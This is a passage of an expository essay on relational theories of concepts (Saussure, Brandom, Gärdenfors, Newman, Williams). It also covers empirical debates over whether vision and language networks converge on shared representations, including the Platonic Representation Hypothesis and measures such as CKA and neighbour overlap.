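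Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons for expecting minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another has reason to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

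But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ both fix the value of some quantity and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are the temperature of a gas, the bias of a die and quantities that stay constant while a random process scrambles everything else. Deception, harm and consent depend on people's customs and interests as well as on physics, and one version of each may not stand out as clearly as temperature does.

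## Arguments that a concept is its place in a system of relations

To explain the word "consent", you have to connect it with permission, refusal and pressure, and with what a person knew when they agreed, because you can't teach it by pointing at something. The relational account holds that every concept depends on such connections to some degree, even a concept of something people can point at. Long before anyone trained a language model, linguists and philosophers developed versions of this account that place the relations in a language, in a community's practices or inside a single mind.

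### Saussure, Sellars and Brandom

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure argued that a word gets its value from its relations to the other words in its language. In the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which colleagues compiled from his lectures, he compared the French "mouton" with the English "sheep". French speakers use "mouton" for both the animal and its meat. English speakers call the meat "mutton", so "sheep" has a narrower meaning, even though both words can refer to the same animal. Saussure also compared words to chess pieces. If a knight goes missing, any object can replace it as long as the players move it as a knight.

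The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, writing in the 1950s, focused more on inference than on contrast. Someone who understands "It is raining" is ready to conclude that the streets will be wet. Sellars held that inferences like this one, which depend on the subject matter and not just on logical form, help give words their meaning. He also included moves from perception to language, such as seeing something red and saying so, and from language to action, such as saying "I'll raise my hand now" and raising it, so his network of relations connected language to the world.

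Robert Brandom developed this into a full theory, inferentialism, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his view, a parrot that squawks "red" at red things has no concept of red, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". People who make a claim commit themselves to its consequences, and others can ask them to justify it. A claim's meaning depends on which inferences are proper, not on which ones a particular speaker draws.

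Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as an account of meaning for language models. One advantage is that the theory can be applied without first deciding whether a model has intentions, since it starts from the norms of a language rather than private mental states. They find a source of norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model according to people's preferences among its answers. They also admit that the theory fits awkwardly with the internal workings of a network, which doesn't operate by manipulating sentences.

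If Brandom is right, an interpreter can't tell which concepts a model has from its activations alone. A model might have a direction that contributes to every inference people draw from "promise" and still lack the concept because nobody holds it to its promises. Conceptual role theory is more useful to interpretability researchers because it places the relations inside the system, where they can measure them.

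### Piantadosi and Hill's case for looking inside

Piantadosi and Hill wrote *Meaning without reference in large language models* partly in reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus taps an underwater cable and listens to two people on separate islands exchanging messages. It learns to predict the replies well enough to impersonate one of the people. But it has never seen a coconut, and its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick one out from a pile of objects. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't acquire meanings, because it has no access to what words refer to.

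Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", which refers to nothing. They also understand "postage stamp" well enough to recognise stamps they have never imagined, such as one made of clear glass, one larger than a house for enormous parcels, or a pheromone that intelligent ants use on their letters. They must know something closer to a role, which links stamps with payment, letters and delivery, than to a list of stamps. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

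A defender of reference could reply that "stamp" refers to everything that is a stamp, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The examples show that speakers pick out stamps by their role, which is a point about what speakers know. Showing that the role also fixes what the word means takes further argument.

Some scientific terms seem to be defined partly through one another. None of the three quantities related by $f = ma$ has a fully independent definition. Most people who use the equation know very little about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass aren't meaningless.

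If meaning comes from relations between internal states, then a model's architecture, training data and objective don't reveal what its states mean. Piantadosi and Hill use this point against critics who say that a next-word predictor can't have concepts. It is equally a problem for the shared-understanding account, which treats training on human text as a reason to expect human concepts, because a model could learn from human text and still connect its states in unfamiliar ways.

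Piantadosi and Hill still expect a good deal of overlap, for a different reason. Astronomers learned about gravity by watching the moon, whose path gravity shapes, and a model may likewise learn about human concepts from the text they shaped. Even a thin record may contain more than it appears to, since mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of just one changing quantity. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that text meets the conditions of the theorems that allow such reconstruction. Piantadosi and Hill treat the overlap as an empirical question, and say that success on tasks requiring knowledge of how concepts relate has partly confirmed it.

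### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made the idea of a "relation" more exact by describing concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness, pitch or temperature. Similar things lie close together in this space. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, such as colour or shape. The concept of an apple combines regions from several domains, with more weight on some than on others.

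Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property occupies a convex region of a single domain. In a convex region, anything between two members is also a member. If two shades count as red, so does every shade between them.

One way to get such regions is to start with a few prototypes, or best examples, and assign each item to the nearest one. An item at $x$ belongs with prototype $p$ and not with $q$ when

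$$\|x-p\|^2 \le \|x-q\|^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2(q-p)\cdot x \le \|q\|^2-\|p\|^2.$$

The second inequality describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region for $p$ is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each rival prototype, and is therefore convex. So a child who has learned a few good examples has divided up the whole space, including the parts she has never seen. The geometry also explains why cases near a boundary are borderline and why some reds are better examples than others.

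This makes it possible to measure a concept's position, which Saussure's contrasts didn't allow. But the theory is only partly relational, because its basic dimensions get their meaning from perception, whereas nobody tells an interpreter what the dimensions of a network's activation space stand for. Convexity is also too easy to satisfy in activation space. If a feature fires whenever an activation points far enough along some direction, it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that region is convex whatever the feature responds to. The invented direction for lies and deceptive cadences would satisfy convexity as easily as a direction for red.

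### If every relation counts

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks and identified a concept with a position in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this view in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If a concept depends on its relations to all the others, then two people who differ in one concept differ in all of them. Suppose you think whales are fish and I don't. Then we have different concepts of a whale, and therefore of a fish, the sea and eventually a lightbulb. We couldn't disagree about whales, because we would be talking about different things. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible. The view would also have the odd consequence that a model might share no concepts with its slightly earlier self, because one more step of training slightly changes a great many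 of its weights.

A relational theorist could say that only some relations make up a concept, so that the concept of a stamp includes its link to payment but not its link to your grandfather's album. But the theorist then needs a principle for separating those relations from ordinary facts about the thing, and many philosophers have followed Quine in doubting that there is one.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that meaning and role can't be the same thing, because the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its words, while its role may not follow from their roles. If you believe that brown cows are dangerous, the step from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the role that "brown cow" has for you, but it doesn't follow from the separate roles of "brown" and "cow". The natural reply, that a belief about dangerous cows isn't part of the meaning, again depends on having a way to separate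 meaning from belief.

Most relational theorists answer that people don't need identical concepts, only similar ones. Fodor and Lepore anticipated this answer and objected that to say two concepts have similar positions in a space, you have to know that it is the same space, with the same dimensions. Deciding whether a dimension of one person's space means the same as a dimension of another's raises the original problem again.

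### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that relations determine content but denied that anyone has to match the dimensions. They proposed comparing distances. Give two networks the same $m$ inputs, and call their activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Measure the distance between every pair of activations in the first network, do the same in the second, and correlate the two lists:

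$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|y_i-y_j\|\big) \quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

The networks can have different numbers of units. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either space makes no difference to $r$.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light intensity at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave the intensities as decimals, the "binary" encoding gave them as strings of ones and zeros, and the "Gaussian" encoding turned each one into a bump spread over five units. The "sequential" encoding left out the measurements and numbered the samples from 1 to 627. They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different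 random weights.

Networks with the same encoding always had correlations above 0.87 between their middle layers, and correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the middle layer from three to ten units, and networks of different sizes with the same encoding still had an average correlation of about 0.93. The middle layers weren't simply copying the inputs, since their correlation with the input patterns averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one.

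These results show that two spaces can be compared, but they are weaker evidence that different systems converge than they appear to be. The inputs in three of the encodings were already similar, with a correlation of nearly 1 between real and Gaussian and about 0.6 between binary and either of the others. The sequential encoding differed most, and networks that used it agreed less with the rest. In the second experiment, their correlation with the real-encoding networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Every network also learned the same five labels, and any two networks that keep the same five groups apart will have some of the same long and short distances.

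An average over all pairs can also hide a single misplaced concept. Each of the 627 samples appears in 626 of the 196,251 pairs, or about 0.3 per cent. If two models agreed about everything except one concept, such as harm, the overall correlation would barely change. To check a particular concept, an interpreter needs to compare that concept's distances to the others in each model.

Townsend (2023) later extended the method to networks that recognise faces and found less agreement, with the relations between categories sometimes varying from one network to another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing similarity structures can mislead researchers about how the systems work.

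Laakso and Cottrell also knew which activation in one network corresponded to which in the other, because the same colour sample had produced both. Their measure compares how similar two structures are once you have paired their points, so it doesn't show that you could pair the points from the structures alone.

### Newman's objection

Matching structures can also be worthless as evidence, as the mathematician Max Newman explained. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, not its qualities. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only structure would amount to knowing almost nothing.

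He first defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that any two members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the second's relation. For example, if you draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

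If all you know about a collection is that *some* relation among its members has the structure of your drawing, you know only how many members it has. You can define such a relation on any collection with the same number of members as the drawing has dots. With teacups, for example, you can pair each cup with its own dot in any way you like, and call two cups "related" whenever a line joins their dots.

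Newman thought that real relations were nearly as easy to find as made-up ones like "related", so counting only the real ones would make little difference. He took a structure in which one event is related to three others and no other pair is related. If the first event has a Roman letter for a name and the others have Greek letters, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has exactly that structure. This relation is trivial but real. Russell might have insisted on an *important* relation, but Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance while knowing only which things they connect.

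Researchers run into a version of this problem when they fit linear maps to activations. Suppose a model produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for each of 50 city names. As long as none of the 50 activations is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map will send them exactly to the cities' latitudes and longitudes. But another linear map will send them exactly to scrambled coordinates that put Paris in Peru. Finding a map that fits those 50 cities therefore shows nothing about how the model represents geography. Researchers avoid the problem by testing the map on cities they didn't use to fit it, where a map fitted to scrambled coordinates should do no better than chance.

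### Naming the relation

Newman's own remedy was to specify the relation. Russell could say something substantial about the unperceived world if he claimed to know what it is for two events to be causally close, and then described the structure that this relation produces. But he could then no longer claim to know only structure.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) give this reply for language models in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared the models' activations for words with brain scans of people taking in the same words in stories. In both cases they name the relation, which is that one word's pattern is among the nearest neighbours of another's. Because they name it, rather than claiming only that some relation in the model matches some relation in the brain, their claim could turn out to be false.

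To test the match, they learned a mapping from scans to activations using about 950 known pairs, then applied it to other words. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates from a vocabulary of 1,291 about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance. One of their mapping methods, Procrustes analysis, essentially rotates one set of points onto the other, so it can't create neighbours that weren't already there. This is good evidence of a partial match, and it answers Newman's objection. However, the mapping relied on the known pairs and missed the right word most of the time.

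Li and colleagues add that the relation in the model and the relation in the brain are the same one. Mathematically, this is true, since both are nearness between lists of numbers. But the model's lists record a network's activations, while the brain's record blood flow. A match between the two graphs doesn't show whether nearness in blood flow does the same job for a brain as nearness in activation space does for a model.

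### Four points on a line

Even knowing which relation connects a set of items may not be enough to identify them. Suppose a model places "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and another system has four unlabelled states with the same spacing. Someone who knows only the distances may be unable to tell which state corresponds to which word.

Of the 24 ways to pair four items with four others, two preserve every distance. One pairs the points in order, and the other reverses the line, sending each point $x$ to $3-x$, so that "hot" takes the place of "cold". The distances give no reason to prefer either pairing. If the points are at 0, 1, 3 and 6 instead, only one pairing works, because each point has a different set of distances to the other three.

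| Equal steps: position | Distances to the others | Unequal steps: position | Distances to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3, 5, 6 |

In the second case, knowing each point's nearest neighbour is enough to identify all four points, without the exact distances. The nearest neighbour of the point at 6 is the point at 3, whose nearest neighbour is the point at 1, and the points at 1 and 0 are nearest to each other. But the irregularities have to be large enough to measure. Points at 0, 1, 2 and 3.1 also allow only one exact pairing, and an error of a tenth of a step could hide it. Later experiments that match whole spaces by structure alone depend on real concepts being spaced unevenly enough for the differences to be measured.

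Logic contains the same kind of symmetry. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. A network might have two states, $a$ and $b$, and an operation that yields $a$ when both inputs are $a$ and $b$ otherwise. The operation is AND if $a$ is TRUE, but OR if $a$ is FALSE, since it then yields FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. The internal relations are the same on both readings. To choose between them, an interpreter would need to know something else, such as which state leads the system to assert a sentence.

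A perfect, unique match between a model's states and a set of things can still leave open what the states are about. Four milestones might stand at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 6 of a road, and four events in a child's life might happen at ages 0, 1, 3 and 6. A model with four states spaced in the same way matches both sequences equally well. If the states are about the road and not the child, something other than the distances between them must make them so.

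### Relations that the system uses

The relations that matter may be the ones the system uses. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams starts from theories on which an internal structure represents an external one by mirroring it. He agrees with Newman that mirroring is easy to find, and also requires that the system exploit it. A rat's place cells are the standard example. Each fires most in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring places excite one another strongly. On several models of how rats plan routes, the rat searches these connections for the shortest way to a goal, and succeeds because they match the layout of its surroundings.

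Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and the differences happened to mirror something in the world. The colours wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system must succeed at its tasks *because* of the match. Distances in a frog's neural activity might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

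For language models, Williams finds some evidence on the first condition in experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked models for the capital of Poland after giving France and Paris as an example, and found that certain layers added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to name another country often promoted that country's capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams suggests that the model may compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and take the same step from "Poland", in which case it would be using a relation between activations. He acknowledges that this goes beyond the experiment.

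The second condition is harder to test because text has a structure of its own. "Warsaw" and "Poland" occur together, and a model could succeed by mirroring those word patterns without mirroring anything about cities. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about which word people were likely to write next. Williams thinks that training decides which kind of success counts. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives the probable word, but if people have also rewarded it for accurate answers, its success depends partly on the facts.

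Even a pure text predictor might track the facts as a step towards predicting words. Williams proposes testing this by changing the geometry of a model's activations, once to bring it closer to the true pairs of countries and capitals, and once to bring it closer to the pairs that occur together most often, which might link Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. If the first change improves the model's performance more, the model was relying on the structure of the world. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then pushed a model's activations for a city away from its true location, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't try a change based on which names occur together most often, and they scored the answers for truth, although the two models they tested had learned only to predict text.

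Williams's solution differs from Piantadosi and Hill's position that a model's training can't settle what it means. For Williams, two networks with identical weights could represent different things if one had learned only from next-word prediction and the other had also learned from people's judgements of accuracy. An interpreter who had mapped every internal relation would therefore still need to know how the model was trained.

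### What remains open without contact with the world

Relations inside a system can show that two of its states are opposites without showing which is hot and which is cold, or whether the scale measures temperature at all. The octopus has the same problem with "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill accept that it lacks part of the concept, including what coconuts look like. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, one that matters a great deal for "coconut" but hardly at all for "justice". On their view, the octopus's concept is incomplete, much as people's concept of water was before they knew its chemistry.

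When the relations among concepts are already in place, matching a few concepts to their real counterparts can settle many of the others. For the four evenly spaced points, identifying "hot" fixes the other three. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle allow 24 pairings that preserve distance, because the circle can be rotated to 12 positions and also flipped. Identifying one hue reduces the 24 to two, and identifying a second leaves only one, unless it is directly opposite the first. Work by Patel and Pavlick, which Piantadosi and Hill cite, suggests that something similar happens in practice. After a few examples that tied words to their real counterparts, language models could match much of the rest.

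Some philosophers think these few connections matter more than their number suggests. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports that Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers behind the brain-scan comparison, thinks models can learn some reference from text but that pointing remains crucial to understanding language. Pointing can also be ambiguous, as Quine's rabbit example shows.

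An interpreter of a language model usually has more evidence than the octopus. She typed the word "hot" herself, so she knows which activation it produced and can use known inputs like this to identify the model's states. But some features deep inside the network, like the one for lies and cadences, don't fire on any particular word. She has to work out what such a feature corresponds to from its relations to states she can already identify, and from what changes when she intervenes on it.

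## Whether independently trained networks agree on which things are alike

Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks all learned the same five labels, so it isn't very surprising that they grouped the colours alike. Agreement would mean more between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as one trained only on photographs and one trained only on text. Several groups have tested for this in large networks since 2024, and they disagree about what the results show.

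### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and under the hypothesis a capable enough network will learn the same model of the world from either.

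To test this, they took images from Wikipedia along with their captions. A vision network produces an activation for each image, and a language model produces one for each caption. For each item $i$, let $N^A_k(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in the vision network, and $N^B_k(i)$ the $k$ closest in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

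$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and one item is a lighthouse. If the ten items with images nearest to the lighthouse's image and the ten with captions nearest to its caption have three items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The score depends only on which items are among the nearest ten, not on how near they are.

Language models and vision networks had more neighbours in common when the language model was better at predicting text or the vision network was stronger. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision networks with one another. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks grouped pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied much more.

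"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few well. A larger network is more likely to find the best available solution. And training favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on complicated ones of their own.

They also have a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Imagine training a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is to give observations $a$ and $b$ the similarity

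$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together and $c$ is a constant. Things that occur together more often than chance would predict end up similar. Since each image corresponds to exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences, and networks trained on either will arrive at the same similarities.

Real images and sentences don't correspond exactly. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture could express a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, so missing information explains at least some of the disagreement. Even so, the highest score for a vision network and a language model was about 0.16 out of 1, which means the two shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.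 They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

### How much agreement chance produces

A score of 0.16 means little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks score very high on some popular measures, and that larger networks score higher.

One such measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once. Let $K$ be a table of the similarities between every two items in one network, and $L$ the same table for the other, both adjusted so that their rows and columns average zero. Then

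$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Suppose two networks give 1,000 items random activations of 8,000 numbers each. In so many dimensions, almost any two activations are nearly perpendicular, so in both networks each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The two similarity tables therefore look alike, and CKA is about 0.9 even though the activations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove that this inflation also affects networks that do have something in common. Real activations are less evenly spread than random ones, so they inflate the score less, but wider networks still tend to look more alike than they are.

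Depth adds to the problem because researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores will be well above a typical one. More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so they could appear to converge even if they didn't.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items:

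1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best layers.
2. Reassign the captions to the images at random, with the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the score again. The activations haven't changed, but captions no longer go with their images, so whatever agreement remains is due to chance.
3. Repeat this, say, 200 times, and choose a cutoff $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
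4. Rescale the real score so that anything up to the cutoff counts as 0 and perfect agreement still counts as 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Neighbour overlap needs little correction. With 1,001 items, each has 1,000 possible neighbours. After a shuffle, each of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among its ten nearest in the other, so the expected overlap is 0.01, however wide the networks are. The cutoff will be somewhat higher, because it allows for shuffles that score high by chance and for the choice of layers. If the cutoff is 0.02, a raw score of 0.16 calibrates to $(0.16-0.02)/(1-0.02)$, or about 0.14.

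Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on nearby items but still compares their distances showed no agreement beyond chance. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

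Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. CKA's chance level is higher in layers whose activations vary in more directions, whereas the chance level of neighbour overlap is the same in every layer. Calibrating the best CKA score across all layers therefore in effect subtracts the highest chance level in any layer, even if the best match was in a different layer. In the LLaMA family of language models, this changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the chance level, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They consider global convergence an open question.

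Shi and colleagues' experiments also raise a doubt about neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had trimmed unusually large values from the activations before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, larger BLOOMZ models agreed less with vision networks at the middle layer than smaller ones did, on both measures. A trend that reverses with such a small technical choice is weak evidence that networks are converging, though this reversal concerns one model family at one depth.

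### Near and far, links and lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. If the results differ, either the measure's scope or its use of distances could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors with a two-by-two design.

| | Relational structure | Metric geometry |
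|---|---|---|
| Local | Do the networks give an item the same nearest neighbours? | Are the shared neighbours also equally far away? |
| Global | Do the same links connect the whole collection? | Are the shared links also equally long? |

The global comparison uses minimum spanning trees. If the items were towns, a minimum spanning tree would be the shortest set of roads connecting them all. Connecting 1,024 items takes 1,023 roads, and the score is the share of roads that appear in both networks' trees.

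To bring in distances, they reduced the credit for a shared link when its lengths differed. After dividing each network's distances by a typical large distance in that network, they gave the link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its two lengths and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network counts for 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, for 0.39 when it is 0.1 and for almost nothing when it is 0.01.

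You and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision networks, which again gave 204 pairs. After calibration, every pair agreed more than chance would predict on both neighbours and trees. Pairs that agreed more about neighbours nearly always agreed more about trees (the rank correlation was 0.968), and both kinds of agreement generally increased with the size of the models. Requiring the distances to match as well made a large difference:

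| Tolerance $\tau$ | Local agreement that remained | Global agreement that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter test always gives less credit for the same mismatch. By a rough estimate that ignores calibration, the local figures are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. The distances are therefore broadly similar, but this may not mean much, because near neighbours tend to lie at similar distances in any high-dimensional space. The stronger evidence is that larger models' advantage shrank as the tolerance tightened. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

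They conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally. Shi and colleagues object that a spanning tree contains much less global information than it seems to. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because a tree without that link could be shortened by using it to replace a longer one. In a test on 136 pairs, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, do reflect the larger layout. They matched more often than chance would predict in almost every pair, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models matched better. So there is good evidence of *some* global agreement, but much less evidence that it increases with model size.

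### How fine the agreement is

Networks can also score above chance by agreeing only about broad topics. Suppose 1,024 items fall into 16 equal topics, such as churches, birds and football, and two networks recognise the topics but choose each item's 10 neighbours at random from within its topic. Every item has 63 possible neighbours, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16. That is as high as the best score Huh and colleagues reported for a vision network and a language model. Calibration wouldn't detect this, because shuffling the captions mixes up the topics too.

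Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested for finer agreement by adding more items. In a small collection, the few pictures of cars will be near one another in almost any network. In a large one, the closest match to a car may be a car in the same pose in the vision network and a caption about the same make in the language model, and these are usually different items. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision networks, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

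A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for such a large collection. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks agreed on rough neighbourhoods but not on which items were closest within them.

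Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the measure, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large collection than in a small one. Their results suggest that the agreement isn't limited to a fixed set of topics. If it were, making a collection 64 times larger would make the score about 64 times lower. When they enlarged a collection by that much, from 256 images to 16,384, the typical score for a vision network and a language model fell only about elevenfold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of vision networks fell much less, and scores between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points stayed about the same.

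Short captions might explain the disagreement, since a caption that says only "a red car" leaves out the pose. Koepke and colleagues therefore generated captions of up to 500 words for the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Agreement rose with caption length at first, but stopped rising between 100 and 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language networks was 83 to 92 per cent of its level between vision networks. A stricter measure, which checks whether two networks put all the distances in the same order, was only 51 to 58 per cent of its level between vision networks.

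CKA depends mostly on a few broad directions in which the activations vary, so these figures fit the view that only coarse structure is shared. Their results for pictures of a single class fit that view less well. The stricter measure there reached 77 to 85 per cent of its level between vision networks, so agreement doesn't simply get worse as the comparison gets finer.

They also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with vision networks, using 55 models, including recent ones. When they judged strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models fell short of the trend Huh and colleagues found, and agreement seemed to have levelled off. When they judged it by text prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued.

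Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of network to animals with different *Umwelten*, a term the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used for the world as a species perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds overlap only in part.

### Weaker and stronger kinds of agreement

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach conflicting conclusions largely because they use different criteria for agreement. They arrange the criteria in a lattice, a partial ordering by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. For example, two networks with exactly the same distances between inputs must also give each input the same nearest neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

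| What has to match | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| All distances | The mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a change of scale | CKA, in Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances | The stricter ImageNet measure of Koepke and colleagues |
| Each item's nearest neighbours | The original evidence of Huh and colleagues |
| The links in the spanning tree | The global comparison of You and colleagues |

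Each of the first three criteria in the table is stronger than all those below it. The last two can't be ranked against each other, because neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. Huh and colleagues claimed convergence by the criterion at the top of the table, but their evidence used one near the bottom, and a high score on a weak criterion can't establish a stronger one.

Shi and colleagues also looked for an intermediate case, where two networks put all the distances in the same order but stretch them differently. They prove that this can happen in a small theoretical model. Learners with two different training objectives eventually agree on the order of all distances, but the distances still differ, with a fixed curve relating one set to the other. If real networks were like this, they would share every relation of the form "a lie is more like a bluff than like a cadence",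 and the disagreement about exact distances would hardly matter.

Real networks, by contrast, differ in which things they represent as more alike, as well as in how much more alike. Shi and colleagues used the distances in one pretrained vision network or language model to predict those in another, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserved order. In a typical pair, the curve removed at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than the line did.

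### Data that people made

Even where networks agree, the agreement may come from human choices reflected in their training data. People photograph what interests them, usually with the subject in the middle, and write captions about the same subjects. If people often photograph and mention dogs together with cats, a vision network and a language model could both place dogs near cats without having learned anything about the animals themselves. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories.

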